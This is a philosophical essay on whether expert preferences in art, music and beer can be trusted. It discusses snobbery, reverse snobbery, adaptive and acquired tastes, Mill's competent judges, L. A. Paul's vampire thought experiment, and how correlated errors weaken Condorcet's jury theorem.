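### Pleasure in the work and pleasure in oneself

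The philosopher Matthew Kieran thinks snobbery threatens everyone's judgments about art, even those of people who aren't snobs. If someone admires a painting out of snobbery, the judgment isn't justified. Kieran also thinks snobbery is far more common in the arts than we suppose. So any of us might be a snob without knowing it, and we can't tell which of our judgments are justified.

Kieran's explanation of how this happens supports the second premise. *The Perniciousness of Higher-Order Evidence on Aesthetic Appreciation* (Sackris and Larsen 2023) quotes him as saying that we enjoy recognizing that we can classify works, or that we know things about them that others don't, because this lets us belong to a group or feel superior to one. A visitor who tells a Monet from a Manet is pleased with himself, and the painting may then seem more brilliant to him.

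Kieran's remedy for snobbery is to cultivate the virtues of character that help people look, listen or taste mainly out of a wish to appreciate the object for its own sake. He contrasts this with a purely reliabilist view, on which a judgment is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A snob who copied an excellent critic would usually be right, but he would not be appreciating anything for its own sake.

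Sackris and Larsen reply that we can't tell from our good motives what is causing our pleasure. One of their examples is *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, a painting that the forger Han van Meegeren passed off as a Vermeer. While people believed the attribution, they considered it one of Vermeer's finest works. Fifty years later, the art historian Hope Werness found it astonishing that anyone could have been fooled. Many early admirers may have sincerely wanted to appreciate the painting for its own sake, but Vermeer's name could still have affected what they saw.

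Critics cannot always avoid snobbery by ignoring a work's fame and price. Many philosophers hold that we must know what kind of work we are looking at to appreciate it properly, so a viewer of an early Picasso should know about cubism and Picasso's part in it. But someone who knows this also knows that the painting is famous and expensive.

This is a serious problem for Kieran's remedy, but Sackris and Larsen go too far when they conclude that a critic merely has different prejudices from a layperson. Even if every judge has some prejudices, some judges may have weaker ones, or ones that matter less to the question at hand. Sackris and Larsen also ask how we could be sure we have removed every outside influence. We couldn't, but an editor choosing a manuscript doesn't need to be sure. She only needs the influences to be small enough that her readers' preferences still depend on the manuscript,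 and she can remove some of them, for instance by taking the author's name off the title page. She can do this without knowing her readers' motives, which she couldn't inspect anyway.

Sackris and Larsen also describe an experiment that bears on whether a work's prestige always matches its quality. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues let more than 14,000 people listen to, rate and download songs online. Some chose without seeing what anyone else had done. The others were in eight separate groups and could see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs reached the top in different groups.

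Sackris and Larsen report that a song's success in these groups was not correlated with its quality, but they quote a passage in which Salganik's team says the two were positively related on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. "Quality" here meant popularity among non-experts who chose alone. If prestige among critics follows the same pattern, someone who relies on it will avoid the worst works but will often be wrong about which of two decent ones is better.

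### The Budweiser drinker

Hales (2007) applies Mill's test to beer in *Mill v. Miller, or Higher and Lower Pleasures*. Beer enthusiasts all have friends who prefer Budweiser to a strong, complex Belgian-style ale. Mill could say that such a friend has never properly tried the ale, since one sip doesn't make anyone a judge of beer. Or he could say that the friend knows the ale is better but chooses the Budweiser because it is easier to enjoy.

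Suppose neither explanation fits Frank. He has spent a year drinking good ales with his friend Greta, he enjoys them, and he still prefers Budweiser. Under Mill's conditions, his preference counts as much as hers. Greta may insist that if he had really learned to taste, he would choose the ale. But then she is disqualifying him because of his answer, which is the mistake Millgram warned against.

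Hales imagines a beer-drinking working man who suspects that Mill's talk of higher pleasures is only upper-class Victorian snobbery. Mill was reading Greek at three, and Alan Ryan told Hales that Mill is not known to have ever entered a pub. If Mill never did, he was not a competent judge of the pleasure of an evening in one.

Hales answers the charge of snobbery on Mill's behalf by ranking pleasures only within a kind. One porter can be better than another, and one Platonic dialogue better than another, but it makes no sense to call a Platonic dialogue better than a porter. He admits it is hard to say how narrow a kind should be. If we can compare a stout only with other stouts, perhaps we can compare an oatmeal stout only with other oatmeal stouts, and then Greta can't say that her ale is better than Frank's lager.

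This reply removes much of the snobbery, because prestige often belongs to whole kinds of thing. Wine has more prestige than beer, and opera more than darts, but Greta probably gains little status by preferring one obscure porter to another. However, it doesn't support the comparisons Mill wanted to make between different kinds of pleasure, such as poetry and push-pin.

Greta might be a snob in several ways, not all of which affect her verdict on the beer. In *Aesthetic Snobbery*, Patridge (2023) distinguishes four kinds of snobbery that philosophers have identified. In social contagion snobbery, the kind Kieran describes, Greta values the ale mainly because it raises her standing. In what Patridge calls straight-up classist snobbery, her view of Budweiser depends on her view of the people who drink it. In both cases her verdict may be false or unjustified.

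The contextual snob's verdict doesn't fit the situation. For example, Greta might complain at a baseball game in July that her cold lager lacks depth. The attitudinal snob has the wrong attitude to her own verdict. Greta may be right that the ale is better, and have good grounds for thinking so, but believe that this makes her a better person than Frank. She would still be a good guide to beer, so an expert's snobbery is not always a reason to ignore her preferences.

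### Undermining a verdict and refuting it

Even if Greta is the kind of snob whose verdict is unjustified, it doesn't follow that Budweiser is as good as the ale. She may have acquired her taste to impress people and still prefer the better beer.

Whiting (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence in Aesthetics*, gives a parallel example from hiring. Erica correctly judges from a CV and an interview that one candidate is the best qualified. A colleague then points out that the candidate is Erica's close relative. Erica now has a reason to doubt her judgment, but she has learned nothing new about the candidate's training and has no reason to think the CV is false. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone can judge the evidence. Whiting mentions snobbery as another bias that can give rise to it.

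Suppose the ale and the Budweiser are equally likely to be the better beer. A careful judge would pick the ale nine times in ten if it were better, and one time in ten if it were worse. If she picks it, the probability that it is better rises to 90 per cent. A pure snob would pick the ale nine times in ten whether or not it was better, so her choice leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

If Greta is as likely to be a snob as not, she has a 90 per cent chance of picking the ale if it is better and a 50 per cent chance if it is worse. When she picks it, the probability that it is better is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent. Our suspicion removes most of the evidence her verdict gave us, but it gives us no reason to favour Budweiser. Even if we were certain that she was a snob, the two beers would still be equally likely to be the better one.

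Real snobs are probably more complicated than this. In *On Snobbery*, Johnson King (2023) argues that snobs sincerely try to identify and evaluate a thing's relevant features, but undervalue whatever they associate with being lower-class. On her account, snobbery distorts their reasoning in predictable ways rather than replacing it. Greta might give Budweiser two out of ten when it deserves four, and still be right that the ale, which deserves seven, is better.

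If Greta's bias is predictable, we can allow for it. We should discount her low opinion of Budweiser, but we have less reason to discount her choice between two ales that carry the same prestige. If she said a cheap lager was better than a fashionable ale, we should take her very seriously, because she would be saying it despite her bias.

### Taste and class

Allowing for bias in this way is much harder if the standards themselves come from a struggle for status. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks people's social class and helps to reproduce it. He relied largely on questionnaires that he and his colleagues gave in France in the 1960s, which asked about people's tastes in things such as music, painting, photography, furniture and food. The answers varied with occupation and education.

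According to Bourdieu, children in educated homes pick up an ease with art that looks like a natural gift. Schools and employers reward it, and people who lack it come to feel their taste is worse. None of this requires conscious snobbery. The British Sociological Association's *Why Snobbery Matters* also treats snobbery as important because of its links to class divisions. It notes that few people would call themselves snobs, though they may enjoy mocking cheap wine or Christmas lights with friends.

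Critics often say that Bourdieu generalized from one country at one time. The American sociologist Richard Peterson later found that high-status Americans often liked many kinds of music, including popular ones, whereas Bourdieu's account might suggest that they would like only prestigious kinds. Bourdieu's defenders can answer that broad taste has become a mark of status. That may be true, but if both narrow and broad taste would confirm the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

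The link Bourdieu found between taste and class also doesn't prove the snobbery objection. We can't tell from this link alone whether schooling taught richer people to hear more in music or only to prefer what is respectable. If only the rich could afford glasses, the ability to read small print would closely follow class, even though the print is real. Likewise, if music lessons are expensive, richer people may hear more in a fugue because they have learned to hear what is in it.

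In some cases the evidence of class interest is more direct. The philosopher A. W. Eaton, as summarized in the Diversity Reading List's *Class, Status, and Aesthetics*, suggests that people in the period she studies distinguished erotic art from pornography when printing began to make erotic pictures widely available. She suggests they found a picture unacceptable because of its availability rather than how arousing it was. If she is right, calling a picture art rather than pornography was a better guide to who could own it than to how good it was. Fraser argues in *Aesthetic Injustice* that judgments of beauty can also be unjust, but calling a judgment unjust is different from calling it false.

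### Knowledge, fashion or a priesthood

Scott Alexander sets out the sceptic's options in *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Good taste might be like physics, where experts know facts that contradict ordinary people's intuitions. It might be like a priesthood with strict rules of ritual purity. The priests agree on the rules, extend them consistently to new cases and feel real disgust when someone breaks them, but an outsider thinks they made the rules up. Or it might be like fashion, where the cool people adopt a sign to recognize each other and drop it once everyone else copies it.

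Alexander also compares taste to grammar. Many rules of grammar are arbitrary, but his English teacher insisted on "I am she", and plenty of people feel that a misplaced apostrophe is simply wrong. He uses this to answer people who defend taste by pointing to their strong discomfort at tasteless work, since people can evidently learn to feel such discomfort when someone breaks a made-up rule.

Alexander is most sympathetic to a version of the priesthood in which the rules come with "semi-fake" justifications. For example, the rule that decorative shutters should be large enough to cover the window sounds reasonable, but hardly anyone minded smaller shutters before hearing it. He gives several reasons for his suspicion besides hoaxes and blind tests. Sophisticated people admired Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and laughed at it by 1950, a change he thinks was too fast to be anything but fashion.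 Leading architects hate each other's buildings. He also says socialists settled some principles of modern architecture by arguing about which style was more bourgeois.

These are good reasons to doubt that experts know which style of architecture is best, but weaker reasons to doubt their comparisons of two buildings in the same style. Admirers of Beaux-Arts and admirers of glass boxes might well agree about which of two Beaux-Arts stations has the clumsier staircase.

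People can enforce a made-up rule for the sake of status even when the rule is useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Three Model Organisms For Taste* describes flag enthusiasts who harshly criticize any design that breaks their code, for instance by placing one colour directly against another without white or yellow between them. They may enjoy catching out people who don't know the code, but this rule, which comes from heraldry, also makes a flag easier to recognize from far away.

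In his reply, *A Matter of Taste*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that taste is everything on Alexander's list, depending on context, and most centrally like grammar. This seems more plausible than choosing one analogy for every case. Grammar includes arbitrary rules, but also rules we need to understand each other.

Alexander himself later separated eight things that people run together when they talk about taste, in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) carried in May. They differ a good deal in how exposed they are to the snobbery objection. One is changing fashion, which is very exposed. Another is the literal ability to understand a work. A reader who knows the history of Soviet communism can see that *Animal Farm* is an allegory, and one who doesn't may take it for a nice story about animals. The first reader may be insufferable about it, but the allegory is really there.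 (Whether noticing it should make him like the book more is a further question.)

### Reverse snobbery

Reverse snobs dismiss difficult work because experts like it. Suppose Frank's friends think craft beer is for show-offs. He gains their approval by drinking Budweiser, and he may be unable to tell the pleasure of belonging from the pleasure of the beer. The first two premises of the snobbery objection, and its conclusion, then apply to him as well as to Greta. Someone who rejects Greta's verdict because of that objection can't simply adopt Frank's.

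Experts can be reverse snobs too. King (2014), in *High Art, Low Art, and the Status of Aesthetics*, points out that we can appreciate a supposedly lowbrow thing in a highbrow way. A brewer might sincerely admire Budweiser for tasting the same from every can, because she knows that faults are hard to hide in such a light beer. But she might also praise it to show that she is too sure of her standing to need the fashionable ale. Alexander makes a similar point about ripped jeans, which confident people can wear even though they would look stupid on anyone else.

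The two biases push in opposite directions, so agreement between Frank and Greta would be better evidence than either verdict alone. If both say they prefer a certain ale, even though Frank's friends will tease him for it, status is a poor explanation for their agreement.

We might also look at what people choose in private. If Greta drinks ale with her friends and Budweiser at home, her public preference is probably for show. If she drinks ale at home too, that counts in her favour but isn't conclusive, because her taste, like Edith's, may have started with a wish to please and outlasted it.

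## The adaptation objection

The adaptation objection applies even to judges with no interest in status. Even if Greta doesn't care what her friends think, we may still have reason to question her taste, because the drinking that qualifies her to judge ale also changes what she likes.

Suppose Hannah, at twenty, loves Tchaikovsky's symphonies and finds atonal music, which has no home key, ugly and shapeless. After studying atonal music for ten years, she would rather hear a string quartet by the atonal composer Anton Webern than anything by Tchaikovsky.

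At twenty, study had not yet changed her taste, but she couldn't follow Webern, so she was not competent to compare him with anyone. At thirty she can follow him, but the study that made this possible has also changed her taste. She has therefore never compared the two composers while she both understood them and had her original taste. The same is true of anyone who judges something that takes years to learn.

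Hannah would prefer Webern whether study had improved her taste or merely replaced it, so we can't use her preference alone to find out whether Webern is better. She may still be right, since her new taste may be better than her old one, but we need other evidence to know.

### Lost capacities

Mill considered a similar problem. Many people start out with "youthful enthusiasm for everything noble" and sink into indolence and selfishness as they get older. They have known both kinds of pleasure and seem to have chosen the lower. Mill denies that they chose it, because he believes that before they devoted themselves entirely to lower pleasures, they had "already become incapable of the other". He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and thinks that in most young people it dies quickly if their work and company give it no exercise.

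This is plausible for a tired clerk who hasn't opened a book in years. But Mill gives no evidence for it beyond his own belief, and it makes his test hard to refute, because he can say that anyone who abandons poetry must have lost the capacity for it. To use this explanation fairly, we need a sign of lost capacity other than the preference itself, such as whether the clerk can still follow a poem when given one.

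A sceptic can turn Mill's explanation against Hannah. Perhaps she had already become incapable of enjoying Tchaikovsky by the time she devoted herself to Webern, and so never calmly chose Webern over him. Something like this seems to happen to film lovers. A contributor to the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds recalls seeing Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-up* two or three times a week when young and leaving each time in rapture, but now considers it Antonioni's worst film. The older viewer presumably knows more about cinema, but may no longer be able to enjoy the film as the younger one did.

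Mill could reply that the capacity for simple pleasures is much harder to lose. This is true of warmth and food, which nobody has to practise enjoying. It is less clear for a big romantic tune, because part of the enjoyment may depend on not noticing how the composer produces the effect.

Suppose we could score Hannah's enjoyment out of ten. At twenty she gets 8 from Tchaikovsky and 1 from Webern, and at thirty she gets 4 from Tchaikovsky and 7 from Webern. She now prefers Webern by three points. But if her enjoyment of Tchaikovsky had stayed at 8, she would still prefer him by one point, however much she had learned about Webern. Her change of preference therefore depends on the loss as well as the gain. If her enjoyment fell because she now hears padding that she used to miss, the loss might be a discovery about Tchaikovsky. If it fell because she has heard the same symphony two hundred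 times, it tells us little about the symphony. (Nobody can really compare enjoyment ten years apart this precisely, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers.)

Mill doubts that anyone who stayed "equally susceptible" to both kinds of pleasure ever calmly preferred the lower. He adds that many people "have broken down in an ineffectual attempt to combine both". This is awkward for him because his competent judges are people who have managed to combine both. Some such people surely exist, for instance a violinist who enjoys playing Webern at work and dancing to pop songs at home. But equal susceptibility requires more than enjoying both, and we can't measure whether her two capacities are equal. We can probably find judges who have kept some capacity for each pleasure, but we can't show that any of them meets Mill's condition exactly.

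### Sour grapes

The standard account of preferences that adapt to circumstances comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. If we measure the fox's welfare by whether he gets what he wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. When people adjust their wants to what is possible in this way, Elster calls their preferences adaptive.

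Mill's tired clerk may be in a similar position, since Mill says people take up inferior pleasures partly because they have no access to any others.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates Elster's complaint that adaptive preferences are not autonomous from an objection by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Sen and Nussbaum judge how well a life is going by what the person is able to do and be, and they worry about people who have learned to want little because they have always had little. A woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely say that she has no wish to read, but her contentment is poor evidence that she is well off. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says such cases are widely used as a reason to reject happiness as an account of wellbeing.

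Hannah's case differs because study has given her more options. She can still listen to Tchaikovsky, so she didn't turn against his music because it was out of reach. She was more like the fox when she was twenty, when she couldn't enjoy Webern without years of work and it was comfortable to believe that his music had nothing to enjoy. If adaptation is a reason to distrust experts, it is also a reason to distrust many of the people who dismiss what experts like.

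But Hannah at thirty still has some of the fox's problem. She can't get her ten years back, and she may now earn her living by teaching atonal music, so it would be painful to admit that Webern bores her. She can still play the Tchaikovsky recordings, but the pleasure she once took in them may be as far out of reach as the grapes. If so, she has a motive to call that pleasure shallow.

### Making oneself like something

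Experts sometimes set out to change what they want, unlike the fox or the woman kept from school. The philosopher Kevin Melchionne distinguishes the tastes we discover from those we acquire on purpose. He treats acquired tastes as adaptive preferences or beliefs, and he thinks self-deception can help to form them. In his view, such tastes have a place in a person's development, but relying on them too much can distort taste as a whole.

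In *Acquired Taste*, Arielli (2018) similarly distinguishes a weak sense of the term from a strong one. In the weak sense, Hannah learns enough to understand Webern and finds that she enjoys him. In the strong sense, she shapes her own preferences until she likes what she used to dislike. An observer may not be able to tell the two apart, because in both cases Hannah may have spent ten years of evenings with the same scores.

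*Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (Arielli, 2016) describes how people mould their own taste. They act as if they already liked the thing, expose themselves to it repeatedly, and spend time with people who like it. They compare it with things they already like, pay attention only to its good points, and choose words that help persuade them to like it. Arielli admits that none of these methods is sure to work.

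We can ask whether each method would have worked just as well on worse music. Hannah could pay attention only to the good points of almost anything, so if she came to like Webern that way, her liking him is little evidence that his music is good. It may be better evidence if she came to like him by comparing his music with things she already likes. A friend might tell her to listen, as she would in Bach, for a canon, in which one instrument repeats another's line a little later. She will find one only if Webern wrote one.

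Her reason for starting matters too. Arielli quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we may prefer bridge to poetry but think it better to prefer poetry. Suppose Hannah made herself like Webern because she already believed that his music was better. If she succeeded, her new preference would result partly from that belief, so she couldn't use the preference as independent evidence for the belief.

Arielli accepts that changing one's own taste involves something quite similar to self-deception, but regards the change as a kind of freedom because it lets people escape preferences their upbringing gave them. That is a good reason to try it, but a freely chosen taste may still have nothing to do with quality.

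### The vampires' testimony

In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher L. A. Paul presents a thought experiment about choices that change the person who makes them. She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and forever. Your friends, whose lives and interests were much like yours, have all done it. They love it and say they would never go back, but they can't really explain why, because only a vampire can know what it is like.

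Paul calls such an experience transformative, a term she defines strictly in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019). The experience must teach you something you could not have learned without having it, and it must also change something central about what you care about. Her everyday example is having a first child. You can't work out beforehand what the new life will be like for you, and by the time you find out, your preferences will have changed.

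The vampires pass Mill's test, because they have lived as both humans and vampires and all of them prefer being vampires. The human who hesitates knows only one side of the question, which was Mill's reason for discounting the pig's opinion. If knowing both lives were enough to settle which is better, we would have to conclude that the vampire's life is better.

Most of us would still hesitate to take the vampires' word for it. In a passage from her book quoted in The Marginalian (2017), Paul finds it suspect to rely solely on their testimony, because their preferences are no longer human. Mill could add that a competent judge must still be able to enjoy both lives, and a vampire has to avoid sunlight. But this would disqualify the vampires only as judges of human life. It wouldn't make the hesitating human a competent judge, so we might be left with no judges.

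Paul asks whether your assessment before or after the change is better. Farbod Akhlaghi, a philosopher quoted in New Statesman's *Thought experiment 4 becoming a vampire* (2024), similarly asks whether your present or future self's preferences matter. Mill's test favours the later self because it has more experience. That is reasonable if the change only added experience, but the vampires' case is troubling because the bite also changed their standard of comparison.

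Hannah's change was slower than a bite and easier to stop. She could have given up after a month, and each year she could compare her taste with what it had been the year before. This may reassure her, but she might approve of every small step and still end up with a taste that her younger self would have hated.

Paul suggests that in such cases we should choose based on whether we want to discover who we will become, rather than on what we think the new life will be like. This might help a student deciding whether to start ten years of study, but not a concert promoter who wants to know whether Hannah is right about Webern.

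### Hearing more

Hannah might defend her verdict by saying that she now hears more. At twenty she wouldn't have noticed if the players had skipped a bar of Webern, and now she would. We can check this without assuming that the music is any good, by playing her altered recordings.

But hearing a missing bar, like tasting the leather in Hume's wine, doesn't show that a person has good taste. In *Aesthetic Taste*, Martínez Marín and Schellekens ask whether taste is perceptual discernment or emotional sensibility. The altered recordings test only Hannah's discernment. Suppose Ivan has had the same ten years of training, catches the same missing bars, and still finds Webern dry. If many people are like Ivan, better hearing can't fully explain why Hannah likes the music.

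We could compare Hannah with people who have heard the recordings just as often but never learned to follow the music. If they remain indifferent, while most people who can follow it enjoy it, her liking probably depends on what she hears. If they enjoy it as much as she does, familiarity may be enough to explain her taste, since people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. We should also check that she still hears everything she used to hear in Tchaikovsky.

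Arielli describes a bolder defence from the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who think that people's basic tastes don't change. A practised reader of nineteenth-century Russian novels enjoys them more because reading them now takes less effort. If Hannah is like this reader, she has gained a skill and kept her taste, so the dilemma disappears. She compares the two composers using the taste she always had, and a lack of skill no longer puts Webern at a disadvantage.

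This may well explain part of what happened to her. But Stigler and Becker's basic tastes are for very general things, such as health, prestige and sensual pleasure, and almost any change would leave those intact. If a cult had trained Hannah to love the sound of a dentist's drill, Stigler and Becker could still say that her basic taste for sensual pleasure hadn't changed. That would be true in their terms, but it wouldn't show that the drill was worth hearing.

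### Remembering the earlier taste

Hannah may also say that she can compare her two tastes because she remembers loving Tchaikovsky. Her younger self could not make the comparison because she did not yet know what it was like to love Webern.

Hannah's memory may be less reliable than she thinks. Melchionne, in *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, draws on psychological research on memory to argue that people often don't know their own aesthetic experience very well. In studies of annoying noises and induced pain, people who looked back on an episode gave too much weight to its most extreme moment and its end. If Hannah's memory works the same way, she may be comparing a Webern quartet with only the climax and last bars of a symphony, leaving out most of what she once enjoyed.

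Putting an experience into words can also distort the memory of it. Melchionne describes a widely replicated study in which people who had described pictures of faces in detail later remembered them less accurately than people who had only looked at them. This is worrying for an expert like Hannah, because much of her training consisted of learning to describe music. But remembering a face for a short time is very different from remembering a taste for ten years, so these studies give us a reason to doubt her memory but do not show that it is wrong.

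Arielli mentions a survey of about twenty thousand people by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jordi Quoidbach. Most said their tastes had changed in the past but expected their present tastes to last. Hannah may likewise see her love of Tchaikovsky as a phase and her love of Webern as her settled taste. If she would have been just as confident at twenty, her confidence now is weak evidence that her taste has stopped changing, and even weaker evidence that it has improved.

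Hannah could check her memory against a record from the time, such as a diary or a list of what she played when she was alone. Either would be better evidence of her old taste than her account of it today. Melchionne discusses the philosopher Krista Lawlor's view that people's reports about themselves are reliable when their behaviour confirms them.

But even a perfect memory would not make her the judge Mill wanted. Mill's judges must be able to enjoy both pleasures, and she could remember enjoying Tchaikovsky after losing the ability to enjoy him. In the same way, a man can accurately remember being in love with someone without feeling anything for her now.

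### Approving of the training

Suppose Hannah says that she chose her teachers, knows how they influenced her, and is glad they did. This seems to distinguish her from the fox, who doesn't know why he no longer wants grapes.

Hannah's approval isn't enough by itself, because it may come from the same training. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses an example by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. On a theory that gives authority to our preferences about our own preferences, she would be more autonomous if she overcame her dislike of washing up. Friedman thinks this gets the case backwards. Hannah's teachers may likewise have taught her both to like Webern and to approve of people who learn to like him.

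Colburn therefore adds that a person's reflection must be independent. It is not independent if the person's commitments have a covert explanation, one that could not be the explanation if the person knew about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn's other example, taken from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes ice cream advertisements on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience members want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious.

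We could apply this to Hannah by telling her everything we know about how her taste formed, including which opinions her teachers praised and how many hours she spent with each composer. If she then says she can't find any reason of her own to prefer Webern, her preference probably had a covert explanation. If she still prefers him and can point to passages that explain why, the preference is more likely to be her own.

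But Colburn's conditions are for autonomy, and a preference can be fully autonomous without tracking quality. Elster contrasts the fox with people who knowingly shape their wants to fit what they can have, which he calls character planning. Colburn thinks this can support autonomy because it need not be covert. Someone moving to a town whose only orchestra plays only Webern might sensibly decide to learn to like his music. She would know what she was doing and approve of it, but she would have done the same if the orchestra had played only a worse composer.

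### Tastes that resist training

Training doesn't always work. Arielli thinks biology makes some inclinations hard to change, and he mentions the frustration of people who want to enjoy modern classical music but can't. If ten years of study could make anyone love anything, Hannah's love of Webern would be no evidence that his music is good. But it is evidence if study usually fails with bad music and often succeeds with good music.

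Resistance can have causes unrelated to quality, though. Children tend to dislike bitter food, and that doesn't make coffee bad. A taste that people acquire easily isn't always a good one, either. Arielli quotes Edmund Burke, whose examples of acquired tastes are tobacco, opium and garlic. Hardly anybody would rank these by how firmly people come to want them.

People who resist the training also tend to drop out before they can join the panel. Suppose 100 students start a ten-year course in atonal music, and 60 drop out because they can't stand it. Of the 40 who finish, 36 prefer Webern to Tchaikovsky. That is 90 per cent of those who finished, but only 36 per cent of those who started. Mill's test excludes the 60 because they never learned to enjoy the music. We can't tell from the 90 per cent figure whether they would have come to enjoy it with a little more study or whether no amount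 of study would have helped.

The best evidence would come from comparing Hannah's responses to different works after the same training. Suppose she also studied quartets by a dozen of Webern's imitators, for as many hours and with teachers who praised them as warmly. If she came to love Webern but is still indifferent to the imitators, the training alone can't explain the difference, so she is probably responding to something in the music.

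This would support her preference for Webern over his imitators, but not for Webern over Tchaikovsky, because she never studied Tchaikovsky for ten years. A listener who had studied both for ten years would be a fairer judge between them. But even that listener would have had to study one of them first and come to the other with a taste that the first had already changed.

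## What agreement among trained judges can prove

Mill left the final decision to the majority of competent judges, not to a single listener like Hannah. A majority can be right much more often than its individual members. One judge may undervalue Tchaikovsky because she has heard him too often, and another may undervalue Webern because he disliked the teacher who played him. If enough judges vote, mistakes like these might cancel out.

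### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved that majority voting can be extremely reliable when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives his two assumptions, competence and independence. Competence means that every member has the same probability of choosing correctly, and that it is greater than one half. Independence means that learning that one member chose correctly makes it no more or less likely that another did. If both hold, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

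1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) works through a jury of three, each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 14.4 per cent, which adds 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. A majority of 25 such jurors is right 84.6 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time, found by adding the probabilities of every split from 51–50 to 101–0.

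Condorcet's theorem may not apply to Mill's appeal to the majority. Saunders (2010) says in a footnote to *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that we can assume it does, since the judges are competent by hypothesis. But the theorem counts judges as competent only if they are more likely to be right than wrong, and it also requires them to be independent. Judges who know both pleasures and can enjoy both equally may not be competent in this sense, and nothing in Mill's conditions makes them independent.

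Mill himself rejected this kind of argument about courts. In *Of The Calculation Of Chances*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), he lists it among the misuses of probability that had made it "the real opprobrium of mathematics". He grants that a judge may be right more often than wrong across all cases, but he thinks the opposite is probably true in difficult cases, where it matters most who is judging. If "some common prejudice or mental infirmity" misled one judge, it would probably mislead most of the others, and adding judges would make a wrong verdict more likely. He is right about the arithmetic. If each of 101 independent judges is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

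Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, so only someone who treats preferences as evidence of quality can use it. On the constitutive reading, where expert preferences determine what quality is, the majority is right by definition, no matter how few judges there are or who taught them.

### Judges from the same school

Suppose the 101 judges all attended the same school. On half of all questions they vote independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. On the other half they all repeat the school's verdict, which is also right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right on 98 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second, or 79 per cent overall. It is wrong about ten times as often as a fully independent panel. We couldn't discover this by testing the judges one at a time, because each is still right 60 per cent of the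 time.

Judges who have never met can still make correlated errors, which are mistakes they share because of a common cause. Daniel and Edith could vote by secret ballot in separate rooms and still make the same mistake, because the same tutor taught them what to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on jury theorems lists shared evidence, concepts and conditions such as noise or heat among the common causes of votes.

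A school's verdict may still be better than any one member's. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, discuss political factions whose members vote as a block. Block voting reduces the effective number of voters, but a faction that decides its vote by an internal majority may be more competent than its average member. If 25 independent founders had decided the school's verdicts by vote, those verdicts would be right 84.6 per cent of the time, and the panel of 101 would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Estlund also points out that voters cannot pool their wisdom if they answer different questions, such as what is good for the country and what is good for their party. The same would be true of a panel on which some judges vote for the better poem and others for the poem that reflects well on their school.

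The extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman uses this example in *Experts* (2001) to question whether a layperson should side with the larger group of experts. He also asks whether a rumour becomes more credible when a fourth person repeats it. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. A follower's agreement does add a little evidence if he would have left had the guru started talking nonsense, but not if he would have stayed anyway.

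### The effective number of judges

We can describe how far judges share their errors by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose n judges each give a poem a score, their errors are equally large, and every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The average of their scores is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With independent judges, the variance of the average (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is one judge's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each judge's error now comes with a share of everyone else's.

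For 100 judges with a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8, so they carry about as much information as five independent judges. Another hundred from the same school would raise the number only to 4.9, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. As *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) observes, there is little point in adding voters whose votes are highly correlated. A prize committee would do better to add five judges from an unrelated school. Even if their errors had the same correlation with each other, they would add the equivalent of nearly three independent judges to the five it has.

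This formula describes averages and can mislead us about majorities. In the example where all the judges repeat the school's verdict together half the time, the correlation is 0.5, so 101 judges count as about two. Suppose instead that each judge separately has a 50 per cent chance of following the school on any question. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if each judge follows a leader with probability π, and the leader is as competent as the judges, the correlation is π². Here that is 0.25, so the judges count as about four, which seems like an improvement.

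In fact the majority does worse here than in the earlier example, because the school has some influence on every question. When the school is wrong, half the judges on average follow it and the other half are right 60 per cent of the time, so only about 30 per cent of the panel votes correctly. When the school is right, about 80 per cent does. The majority therefore almost always sides with the school, and 101 judges are right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than one judge alone. In the earlier example, the school had no influence on half the questions, and on those the majority could correct individual mistakes.

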